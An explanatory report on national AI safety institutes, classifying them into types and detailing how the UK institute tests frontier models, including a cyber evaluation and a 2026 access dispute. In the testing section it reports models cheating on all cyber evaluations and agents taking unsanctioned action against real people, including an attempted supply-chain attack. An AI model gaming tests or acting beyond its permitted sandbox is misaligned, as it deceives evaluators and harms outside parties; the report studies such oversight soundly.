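# Types of national AI safety institute and whether their capacity can be compared

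## What is a national AI safety institute, and why compare them?

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Britain and the United States announced the first two in late 2023, and other governments have since founded their own or given the role to an existing agency. The institutes' official names vary (the British one is now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI), and so does their work. Some test AI models with their own staff, while others mainly write standards, pay outside researchers or link existing agencies. Politicians, journalists and campaigners still compare them, usually by budget, to judge how well a government can deal with AI.

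### From a taskforce to a network

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is an AI system that is trained on a very large body of data and can serve many purposes. Part of the taskforce's job at first was to speed up Britain's own capability in the technology, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. By September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 26 October the prime minister announced that it would become an AI Safety Institute, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), to a House of Lords committee. The government launched the institute on 2 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The launch put the taskforce "on a permanent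 footing", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

Before the Bletchley summit, companies briefed officials on the risks of their most advanced models. At the summit, the participating companies committed to independent testing, according to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024). This gave governments a reason to employ people who could do the testing. The United States announced its institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. The institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 NIST called it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Japan set up an institute in February 2024. Singapore gave the role to an existing research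 centre at Nanyang Technological University, and the European Union gave it to its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. Mohanty and Bharadwaj report that this series of foundings has been nicknamed the "Bletchley effect".

The bodies already differed a good deal. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) surveyed seven jurisdictions and found that only the British, American and Japanese institutes clearly followed one model. These three were technical government bodies with no regulatory powers, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and testing as their core work. The EU's AI Office had a far wider mandate. France seemed to be taking a different approach, with more weight on innovation, and there was too little public information to classify Singapore and Canada.

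At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement promising an international network of these bodies. Its members first met in San Francisco that November. CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists the founding members in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy are not on the list, although they signed the Seoul statement, and Kenya is on it without having signed. CSIS took the presence of France, Kenya and Australia as a hint that more institutes would follow, so a government could evidently join the network before it had an institute. The same ten were members in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), although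 the group had by then dropped "safety institutes" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### A definition with "and/or" in it

The closest thing to an agreed definition is a sentence in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The signatories praised efforts to create or expand public and state-backed bodies, including AI safety institutes, whose role is to "facilitate AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance".

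Taken literally, the "and/or" covers seven kinds of body. Three do one of the listed tasks, three do two, and one does all three. Six of the 21 possible pairs of different kinds have no task in common. For example, a body that only tests models and a body that only writes guidance both qualify. The verb "facilitate" broadens the definition further, because it includes a ministry that pays a university to study AI safety but does no research itself.

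Leaders at the same summit also adopted a Seoul Declaration with even broader wording. In the version on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, they express support for "research programmes and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". A supervisory body enforces rules on companies. The British government had ruled out that role for its own institute six months earlier, writing that it "is not a regulator".

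In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) read the Seoul sentence as narrow, because it doesn't mention studying the opportunities of AI or strengthening national resilience, both of which the German government wants from its new institute alongside the study of risks. They are right about subject matter, since the sentence confines an institute to safety, but it leaves open what the institute must be able to do about safety. That openness was probably needed to get eleven signatories with such different arrangements to agree. A stricter test, such as the one Araujo and colleagues applied to their first wave, would make comparison easier but would exclude most of the present members.

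### What testing involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The governments at Bletchley described such models as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the threshold rises as models improve. An institute that could test the frontier models of 2024 may be unable to test those of 2026 with the same staff and computers.

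A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold, in an area of risk. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four such areas: help to criminals and attackers (with cyberattacks or biological weapons, for example), harm to society, the strength of a system's safeguards, and abilities that could let a system escape human control. Testers evaluate safeguards by attacking the system, by hand or with automated tools, to see what gets through. The government warned that evaluations might not find the full extent of a model's capabilities, and said the institute would not designate any system as "safe".

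Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before the developer releases a model to the public. UK AISI lists it first among its activities. The tester needs access to the unreleased model, which developers in the United States provide under voluntary agreements. An institute can get this access with a small budget. In 2024 the American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff, and its director, Elizabeth Kelly, told CSIS that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with it on tests.

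### Capacity and its indicators

Capacity is what an institute can do with the people, money, access and authority it has. Nobody can observe this directly, so people comparing institutes rely on indicators, which are observable figures or facts that stand for something unobserved. Headcount, for example, is often used as an indicator of capacity.

Indicators can measure an institute's inputs, outputs or outcomes. Inputs are chiefly money and staff. Outputs are what the institute produces, such as tests and guidance. Outcomes are what changes as a result, such as a company repairing a safeguard, a minister changing a decision or an attack failing. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the British government announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI to test new AI systems and develop technical standards. The money is an input, and any tests and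 standards that follow will be outputs. The announcement could not show whether Britain is safer, because that is an outcome.

Governments ultimately care about outcomes, but these are the hardest thing to credit to an institute. UK AISI's founding paper gave it no responsibility for decisions to release a model, so it can affect releases only by influencing the companies or ministers who make those decisions. Its original mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, which is sensible but hard to measure because surprises that never happened can't be counted.

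Outputs are easier to count, but a count can mislead. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes an American institute that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Counting its reports would not show whether the staff had stopped testing models or had only stopped publishing their results.

### Who compares institutes, and for what

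Legislators do it when they set budgets. On 25 June 2026, the US House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write US CAISI into law. Congress had given the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he conceded nobody could yet know how much money the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on its number of technical experts, because it was unclear how many it needed.

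Foreign institutes are a convenient benchmark because the proposals span a tenfold range and there is no settled way to choose among them. In *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, the Center for AI Policy told Congress that the United States had announced less funding than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore. That ranking mixes a regulator and a university research centre with bodies that test models. The sums are also hard to compare. In the figures that Araujo and colleagues collected in 2024, Britain's £100 million ran until 2030, America's $10 million covered 2024/25, and the amounts for the EU and Singapore were set-up funding.

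Comparing only the British and American institutes removes some of these problems. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the American budget at roughly a tenth of the British one, and the Associated Press story puts it at about an eighth. Both ratios depend on what the budget includes. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for US CAISI this year, because the centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. If $10 million is an eighth of the British budget, $15 million is nearly a fifth.

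A budget can also be based on the cost of an institute's tasks. The think tank IFP estimated that US CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out its duties on AI readiness under the federal government's AI Action Plan. This seems the better method for a legislator, since it ties the money to the centre's duties. It does not show whether another country's institute, with different duties, is stronger or weaker.

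Donors planning assistance need to compare more than institutes' budgets. The Seoul signatories named the "mutual strengthening of research, testing, and guidance capacities" as one possible step, and a government that wants to strengthen a partner has to know which of these the partner lacks. A small budget is a poor guide to this, because the partner might be short of engineers or computing power, or it might have both but no developer willing to give it a model before release. Governments that have not yet built an institute also need this more detailed comparison. India's government was in that position in 2024, when Mohanty and Bharadwaj urged it to consider one.

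States may also want to check one another. If several governments pledged to build the capacity to test frontier models, each would want some evidence that the others had done so. The Seoul Statement offers little help, because its signatories said that they intended to "report progress" but did not fix a measure of it. Germany's case shows that the evidence needed depends on the wording of the pledge. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish an institute, and Pralle and colleagues describe the decision as implementing Germany's Seoul commitment. The institute began as a virtual one, with a nucleus drawn from the federal cybersecurity office and the federal network regulator. That is enough to satisfy a promise to support the development of institutes, but a promise to be able to test a frontier model before its release would require evidence beyond the institute's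 existence.

When two governments each have a body that counts as an AI safety institute, an outsider may want to know whether budgets, staff numbers and publications show which one can do more. These figures might mean the same thing everywhere, or they might be comparable only between institutes of the same type. They might also be comparable only for one function at a time, so that an outsider could compare two institutes' testing, or their funding of research, but not their overall capacity.

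## Into what types do the institutes fall?

Comparing institutes only within a type requires a list of types, and researchers have not agreed on one. They have published several since 2024, each with its own criterion, so an institute can be grouped with different institutes in each list.

### The published classifications

Araujo and colleagues group the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" and identify three functions for them: research, standards and cooperation. Research is mostly empirical work on how advanced AI systems behave. Standards are guidelines and protocols for others to follow, and cooperation means bringing governments, companies and researchers together. Testing contributes to all three, so it is not a separate function. For example, a test can produce a research finding and later become a benchmark in a standard.

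The scheme classifies institutes by their resemblance to the British original. This is a good way to trace how the idea spread, but it hides a large difference among the institutes it groups together. Japan's institute had announced that it would not do research and development (R&D) and planned to adopt tests developed by partners abroad.

In September 2024 Alex Petropoulos listed the institutes' roles in a table in the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. He gave Britain and the United States the same three roles: R&D, standard setting and international coordination. The EU has regulation in place of R&D. Japan, Singapore and France have only R&D, which Japan's institute had ruled out. Petropoulos and Araujo's team were writing within weeks of each other, and the contradiction suggests that they had little information. Petropoulos also separated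 new institutes from repurposed ones, and expected the new ones to move faster. Singapore was already an exception, since its repurposed centre had attacked a frontier model to test its safeguards while other institutes were still hiring.

Other researchers listed functions but did not classify institutes by them. Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, reported on an expert workshop whose participants thought institutes could evaluate models, develop standards and coordinate third parties. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, proposed evaluation, foundational research and information exchange as functions.

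CSIS identified nine functions in the institutes' public statements. Most members of the International Network intended to perform the same seven, and only the EU's AI Office would also investigate breaches of regulations. The list therefore does little to distinguish the institutes, and a new institute can easily announce a function. CSIS found more variety in the host bodies. The British, American and Japanese institutes sat in government departments or agencies for technology and standards, while South Korea's and Singapore's sat in research organisations.

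The newest classification turns on legal force. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied places that have no frontier developer of their own, which leaves out the United States and China. They group them by who tests AI models and whether anyone has to:

- The EU obliges developers to test.
- In Britain, Japan and Canada the state does the testing, and developers take part by agreement.
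- Singapore and India publish methods that nobody has to use.
- Australia and the United Arab Emirates rely on authorities that already had a hold over someone, such as a central bank over the banks it supervises.

These classes, however, describe national rules rather than institutes. Of Australia's 25 provisions on evaluation, 13 come from the state of New South Wales and would exist even if the country had no AI safety institute.

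One can also sort institutes by subject matter, which can differ even between institutes that test models in the same way. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes a disagreement in Germany about how broad an institute's remit should be. The industry association Bitkom wants an institute that studies only threats from frontier models. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence favour a remit that extends to privacy, employment and health care.

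The 2024 schemes all describe the institutes as they were that year, when most were a few months old. The Trump administration has since given the American institute a mission that puts more weight on national security and competitiveness. The British institute has no legislative basis, and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Singapore's and Canada's institutes, too obscure to classify in 2024, had written guidance for evaluators by July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute. So had France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which didn't exist under that name in 2024. Australia and Germany have also founded institutes. The UK has coordinated the International Network since December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations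 driven forward*.

### Four types and a rule for assigning them

What an institute spends its resources on is a better criterion than its name, plans or ministry, because nobody can spend the same hour or pound twice. On that basis there are four types:

- An in-house evaluator mainly tests models with its own staff.
- A standards and measurement body mainly produces test methods, guidance and standards for others to use.
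- A research-funding programme mainly pays outside researchers.
- A coordination network links existing agencies or laboratories and has little staff of its own.

A coordination network is defined by who employs the people doing the work, while the other types are defined by what those people do. Because the agencies in a network may well test models, the classification has to start with staffing. If partner agencies supply and pay for most of the people who do the work, the body is a coordination network. Otherwise, its type depends on whether testing, standards work or grants take the largest share of its money and staff time.

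A small change in spending can change an institute's type. Suppose an institute spends £10 million a year: £4 million on grants, £3.5 million on testing and £2.5 million on standards. It counts as a research-funding programme, although 60 per cent of its spending goes on work by its own staff. If it moves £300,000 from grants to testing, it becomes an in-house evaluator.

None of the published classifications breaks an institute's spending down by function. The assignments in the table therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as what the institute has produced, whom it hires and what outside researchers have found. "Good" means this evidence agrees. "Mixed" means it agrees on what the institute does but does not show how much of its work goes to each function. "Thin" means there is little evidence beyond announcements and brief descriptions.

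| Jurisdiction and body | Type | Secondary functions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: UK AISI | In-house evaluator | Research, test tools, coordinating the International Network | Good |
| South Korea: institute at a state-funded research organisation | In-house evaluator | Research | Thin |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | In-house evaluator | Advice to regulators, international governance | Thin |
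| United States: US CAISI | Standards and measurement body | Testing models, research | Mixed |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Standards and measurement body | Surveys, international cooperation | Mixed |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Standards and measurement body | Research, testing | Thin |
| Canada: Canada's institute | Research-funding programme | Government-directed research, testing (planned) | Mixed |
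| France: INESIA | Coordination network | Test methods, guidance | Thin |
| Germany: AI Security Institute | Coordination network | Advice to government, links with foreign institutes | Mixed |
| India: AI safety institute | Coordination network | Unclear | Thin |
| China: Chinese AI Safety Network (as of 2024) | Coordination network | Unclear | Thin |
| European Union: AI Office | None of the four (regulator) | Testing, codes of practice | Good |
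| Kenya: no confirmed institute | None | Unclear | Thin |

Among the larger institutes, the American one is the hardest to classify. Its best-known early product was draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models, and the International Network's 2026 guide to good practice builds on a NIST document. The group of outside organisations that NIST first convened for the institute now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). This suggests that the institute is a standards and measurement body. But it also tests models, and much of that work never becomes public. If it were classified by how its staff spend their hours, it might well be an in-house evaluator.

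Singapore's institute works largely on how to test AI rather than on funding research, although it grew out of a university research centre. Its July 2026 paper, for example, explains how to evaluate a whole AI system and not just the model inside it.

Canada's classification rests partly on an interview in which an expert told Schwab and colleagues that one body runs academic research programmes and another does research at the government's direction. Schwab and colleagues also report that the institute has been renamed the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, although the British institute was still using the old name in July 2026.

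The evidence on India and China is weakest. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) noted that India was holding public consultations on an institute in October 2024, and Schwab and colleagues now count an Indian institute without enforcement powers. *AI Safety Institute Landscape* describes it as a hub with partner institutions as spokes, but this web page is anonymous and deserves little weight.

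The Chinese network may not be an AI safety institute. Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement and no Chinese-language website. They could not tell whether the network had contributed anything to the projects on its English site or whether its members would have done the same work without it.

### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office tests models and helps write codes of practice, as an institute might, but it can also enforce the law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them by attacking them, and it lets the Office supervise and fine those developers. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, and only the Office could act on its findings. South Korean law also requires AI developers to assess risk, but the country's institute does not enforce it.

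Petropoulos argued in 2024 that the Office "is not an AI Safety Institute", because the European Commission had given it an institute's duties only when governments announced the International Network, and its main job was to enforce the Act. Petropoulos added that the Office still had no head of its AI safety unit more than 104 days after its launch, whereas the British institute had published a progress report after 81. That difference reflects how the two bodies hired in their first months more than what either is for. The point about the Office's main job is stronger, because none of the four definitions includes enforcement.

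Classifying the AI safety unit separately from the rest of the Office would overlook that its testers work for an enforcer. CSIS expected the unit to have about 50 staff and to do most of what an institute does. Variengien and Martinet point out that the Office has legal guarantees of access to models, guarantees that other institutes often lack. A comparison that left out these powers would misjudge the unit, because 50 testers who can demand access are not equivalent to 50 who depend on companies to grant it voluntarily.

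The alternative is to add a fifth type for regulators, which would now have one member. It may gain more, since bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would legally require developers to carry out evaluations. Schwab and colleagues report that none has passed, and two Chilean experts did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form.

### Australia and Kenya

Australia's institute began work on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. The government has committed A$29.9 million to it. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) quotes Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, calling it "a national testing capability". The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released the plan for setting it up after a freedom-of-information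 request. The plan also describes a capability for monitoring, testing and sharing information. Job adverts quoted on the personal blog hey.paris cover weapons misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are typical subjects for an evaluator.

But testing is only one of three goals that Australia's AI Safety Institute lists on its website. The others are to support regulators and agencies, and to shape how AI develops and how governments deal with it internationally. When the government announced the institute in November 2025, Information Age reported that it would also ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law, but Schwab and colleagues found that it has no enforcement powers. If staff come to spend most of their time on requests from regulators, the institute will be an advisory body, which none of the four types covers. "In-house evaluator" is a reasonable guess at its type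 until it has published a year of work.

There is no good evidence that Kenya, a founding member of the International Network, has an institute. In 2024 it had not said whether it would set one up. Schwab and colleagues looked at twenty jurisdictions, including Kenya, and found an evaluation body in eleven, but not in Kenya. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes building on Kenya's role with an institute for the whole continent, which would test models developed in Africa and study risks there. Kenya might still have no national institute if this regional one were created.

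The Kenyan bill would have a regulator accredit auditors of AI systems. Kenya could therefore gain legal powers over developers before it has a public body to test their models. For now, anyone compiling figures should record Kenya's staff and budget as missing rather than zero, since officials may be doing related work under another name.

### Do the types hold up?

Most of these institutes are hybrids. Kelly, the American institute's director in 2024, told CSIS that research, testing and guidance reinforce one another in a "virtuous" cycle. If so, any division of staff time among the three is partly artificial. For example, an engineer who designs a test, runs it on a model and writes up the method has done the work of both an evaluator and a standards body.

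An institute's type can also change. Germany's institute is currently a coordination network because two existing agencies form its core, one covering security and the other safety. But the government has announced a second phase with a broader remit and more capacity. Pralle and colleagues discuss turning the institute into a limited company owned by the federal government, and under current proposals it would systematically test frontier models. If it hired its own testers for this, it would become an in-house evaluator. Canada may be moving the same way, since its national research council has advertised for people to evaluate frontier models. The table therefore gives each institute's type as of late 2026, except where the evidence is older.

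The rule separates Britain from Japan, which is its most awkward result. Araujo and colleagues put them in one wave, and CSIS found them under similar hosts. Schwab and colleagues put both countries in the family where the state does the testing. OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* (2024) called the two institutes "very similar". But none of these judgements depends on the institutes' daily work. Schwab and colleagues placed Japan in the state-testing family because of a government purchasing guideline that makes suppliers show their products have passed certain checks. Araujo and colleagues found that, of the first wave, only Britain had published significant work on concrete evaluations by the autumn of 2024. This difference in work matters more for judging capacity than the institutes' similarities on paper.

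The types are worth keeping, mainly because they help readers see which figures are misleading. A research-funding programme can support a hundred researchers with a handful of employees, so its headcount looks tiny beside an evaluator's. A coordination network can have almost no budget of its own while its member agencies pay for a good deal of work. Types also help a government that is planning an institute, which has to decide whether to hire testers, write methods, pay universities or link the agencies it already has before it can know how much money or how many people it needs. There is still a good case for dropping types altogether, because thirteen jurisdictions are few enough to describe one by one, and Canada is the only one of its type, so comparing only within types would leave nothing to compare it with.

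## How does an institute that tests models itself work?

UK AISI, a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is the clearest case of an institute that tests models itself. In its annual report for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) credits the institute with testing more than 30 of the most advanced models and securing access agreements with the major developers. The institute has over 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the British government called the institute's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body.

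The AI Security Institute's website lists a budget of £66 million a year. That figure may be out of date, because the same page lists Adam Beaumont as interim director, and *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete had the job by September 2026. DSIT's research budget for the four years from April 2026 includes £240 million for the institute, an average of £60 million a year. It is unclear whether the £240 million includes the extra £120 million that the Treasury announced in 2026.

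### From access to publication

To evaluate a model, an institute first needs access to it. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer, so the institute needs the developer's consent to test one before release. Sometimes it receives an early version. In November 2025, for example, the AI Security Institute described tests on a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download its parameters and run it, so the institute can test it without consent.

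The staff then choose what to test for. The four risk areas in the institute's founding paper have become seven research areas on its website:

- help with cyberattacks
- the strength of safeguards
- alignment, or whether a system behaves as its makers intend
- control, or how to oversee a system that does not
- autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself or evade control
- influence on people's views
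- society's resilience as AI spreads

The institute also tests for chemical and biological risks, but a published evaluation usually covers only one area. For instance, the post on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 covers hacking skill, and the one on GPT-6 Astra covers whether the model carries out unauthorised attacks.

The next step is to build the tasks. For cyberattacks, the institute uses two kinds. A narrow task tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, and the staff grade its difficulty by how much experience a human would need to solve it. A cyber range is a simulated network of computers that experts build with deliberate weaknesses, and the model has to carry out a long attack on it by itself.

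The institute runs its tests in Inspect, software that it wrote and released as open source in April 2024. Inspect gives the model its instructions, lets it use tools over many turns and scores the result, sometimes using a second model to do the scoring. When the task involves hacking, the model works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting real systems. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that other national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect, including some in the United States.

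A model can pass a test by cheating, so staff read the transcripts of what it did as well as looking at its score. They have built further tools to help with this, such as Inspect Scout and Transect. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Testing can also do harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, the institute found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). On 1 October the institute described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. An institute that tests models therefore has to spend part of its budget on containment, unlike a body that only writes guidance, which does not run this risk.

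The institute first shares its findings with people who can act on them. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute recommends ways for developers to reduce risks and that its tests had found many vulnerabilities in their models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The developer then decides what to fix and when to release. Findings also reach national security agencies and foreign governments and inform policy decisions, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Most of these exchanges are private, so it is hard for outsiders to know how often a finding has delayed or changed a release.

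Publication is the last step and covers only part of the work. The AI Security Institute's blog has about forty posts from February to late October 2026, but only about five mainly report tests of particular new models. The rest cover methods, tools, partnerships and broader research. The institute's main publication, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, pools two years of evaluations. It found that models had begun to complete expert-level cyber tasks in 2025, after managing only apprentice-level ones in 2023. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks had risen from under 5 per cent in late 2023 to over 40 per cent.

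### An evaluation in numbers

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is one of the fuller public accounts of a test. The test's practical purpose was to find out how long defenders have to prepare. A developer can monitor the users of a closed model and ban the dangerous ones, but it can't do this once it publishes the model's parameters. If open models trail closed ones by six months, defenders have about six months before anyone can use today's best hacking abilities without those controls.

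The institute compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It used 70 of its 96 narrow tasks to allow comparison with older results. Of these, 18 were for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with ten years or more in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. When the institute repeated the comparison on all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed ones.

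The second test used a range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The institute estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model generally made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed models on the narrow tasks | Result on the range | Cost of a full range run |
|---|---|---|---|
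| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

The institute concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the range than a seven-month-old model that was itself behind the frontier. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the range must therefore have been longer than seven months.

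The institute treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and it is unclear from the trajectory whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. The ranges also had no active defenders. However, the institute may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it had not tuned its setup to get the most out of them. It also warned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had shown in April.

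The evaluation did not depend on early access, because the open models could be downloaded and the closed models they matched had been out for months. The same month, the institute and US CAISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. They used a public Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

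### Pay, computing power and permission

An institute that tests models itself needs people whom AI companies also want to hire. UK AISI has recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although it pays less than the private sector. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff its "most critical asset" and credit the institute with bringing top talent into government. Keeping such people can also be difficult. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving had left his post as chief scientist by October 2026, though the institute's website lists him in that role.

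The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in national programmes. Because it shares these programmes with other researchers, the figure does not show how much computing the institute uses.

Some tests are cheap to run. A full run on the range with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85 at the developer's advertised price, or about $850 for ten runs. At that price, the wages of the people who design and check the test must exceed the cost of running it. Running costs may rise, however. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the institute found models solve harder tasks when they can use more computing, and that it warned "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An institute that can't afford long runs could underestimate what a model can do, however good its staff are.

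More funding can solve much of an institute's problem with pay and computing, but it doesn't secure permission to test an unreleased model. Developers grant that permission voluntarily, and in September 2026 the White House intervened.

### The access dispute of September 2026

The first sign came on 9 September. Anthropic had left UK AISI out of the pre-release tests of its Mythos 5.1 model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). This was the first time the institute had missed such tests of an Anthropic model. The exclusion looked at first like the company's own choice, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described it that way. Anthropic had made the model available only to certain American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen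 access.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Stan, a senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report the next day. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), the request reportedly covered models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

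The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher's summary of that report says the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. Neither the companies nor Donald Trump's representatives immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

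Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The institute went without Mythos 5.1 for longer, at least 32 days if it regained access on 11 October.

The institute lost the chance to do some of its most distinctive work in those weeks, but nothing suggests that it lost staff, money or skill. Anyone who measured its capacity by the number of models it tested before release would have seen a fall and might have blamed the institute, although the number of publications probably did not fall. The institute published its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, in the middle of the dispute, and posts on test security and good practice for developers followed within two weeks. A publication date does not show when the testers had the model, or whether they had it before the public did.

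Access therefore has to be recorded separately from staff and budget, with a date. The description "has agreements with the major developers" was accurate for UK AISI in July 2026, but it did not indicate what would happen in September.

### South Korea's institute

South Korea's institute is probably a smaller body of the same type, but the evidence is thin. Comparing it with UK AISI would require knowing at least how many of its staff run tests, which models it has tested, and whether any developer gave it a model before release. The International Network met in Seoul in July 2026, but hosting or attending a meeting is not evidence of any of these.

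A small institute can still do part of what UK AISI does. Inspect is free, and so are the parameters of open-weight models. At UK AISI's estimated price, ten runs of GLM-5.2 on a similar range would cost about $460. Building the range would be harder because it takes experts, and so would getting early access to American models. If South Korea's institute tests only models that are already public, it would still be an in-house evaluator, but it could not warn a developer before release.

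### Legal power and the risk of being outgrown

Without new legislation, UK AISI can't compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute relies on goodwill it can no longer take for granted. Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* in October whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

A British law would probably not have settled the September dispute. The White House had made the request, so a British duty to hand over the same models would have left the companies with conflicting demands from two governments. A law could have let ministers threaten, for example, to keep a model off the British market until the institute had tested it. That threat is weak against a developer that is not offering the model in Britain anyway, as with Mythos 5.1. According to the Telegraph, lobbying by a minister restored access.

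Voluntary access also has advantages. The institute says that working closely with companies gives it privileged access to how they develop models and lets it support their safety decisions. A company compelled to give access might hand over only the model. This is a good reason to protect informal cooperation, but a legal minimum for access wouldn't necessarily destroy that cooperation, and would help if a developer lost interest in it.

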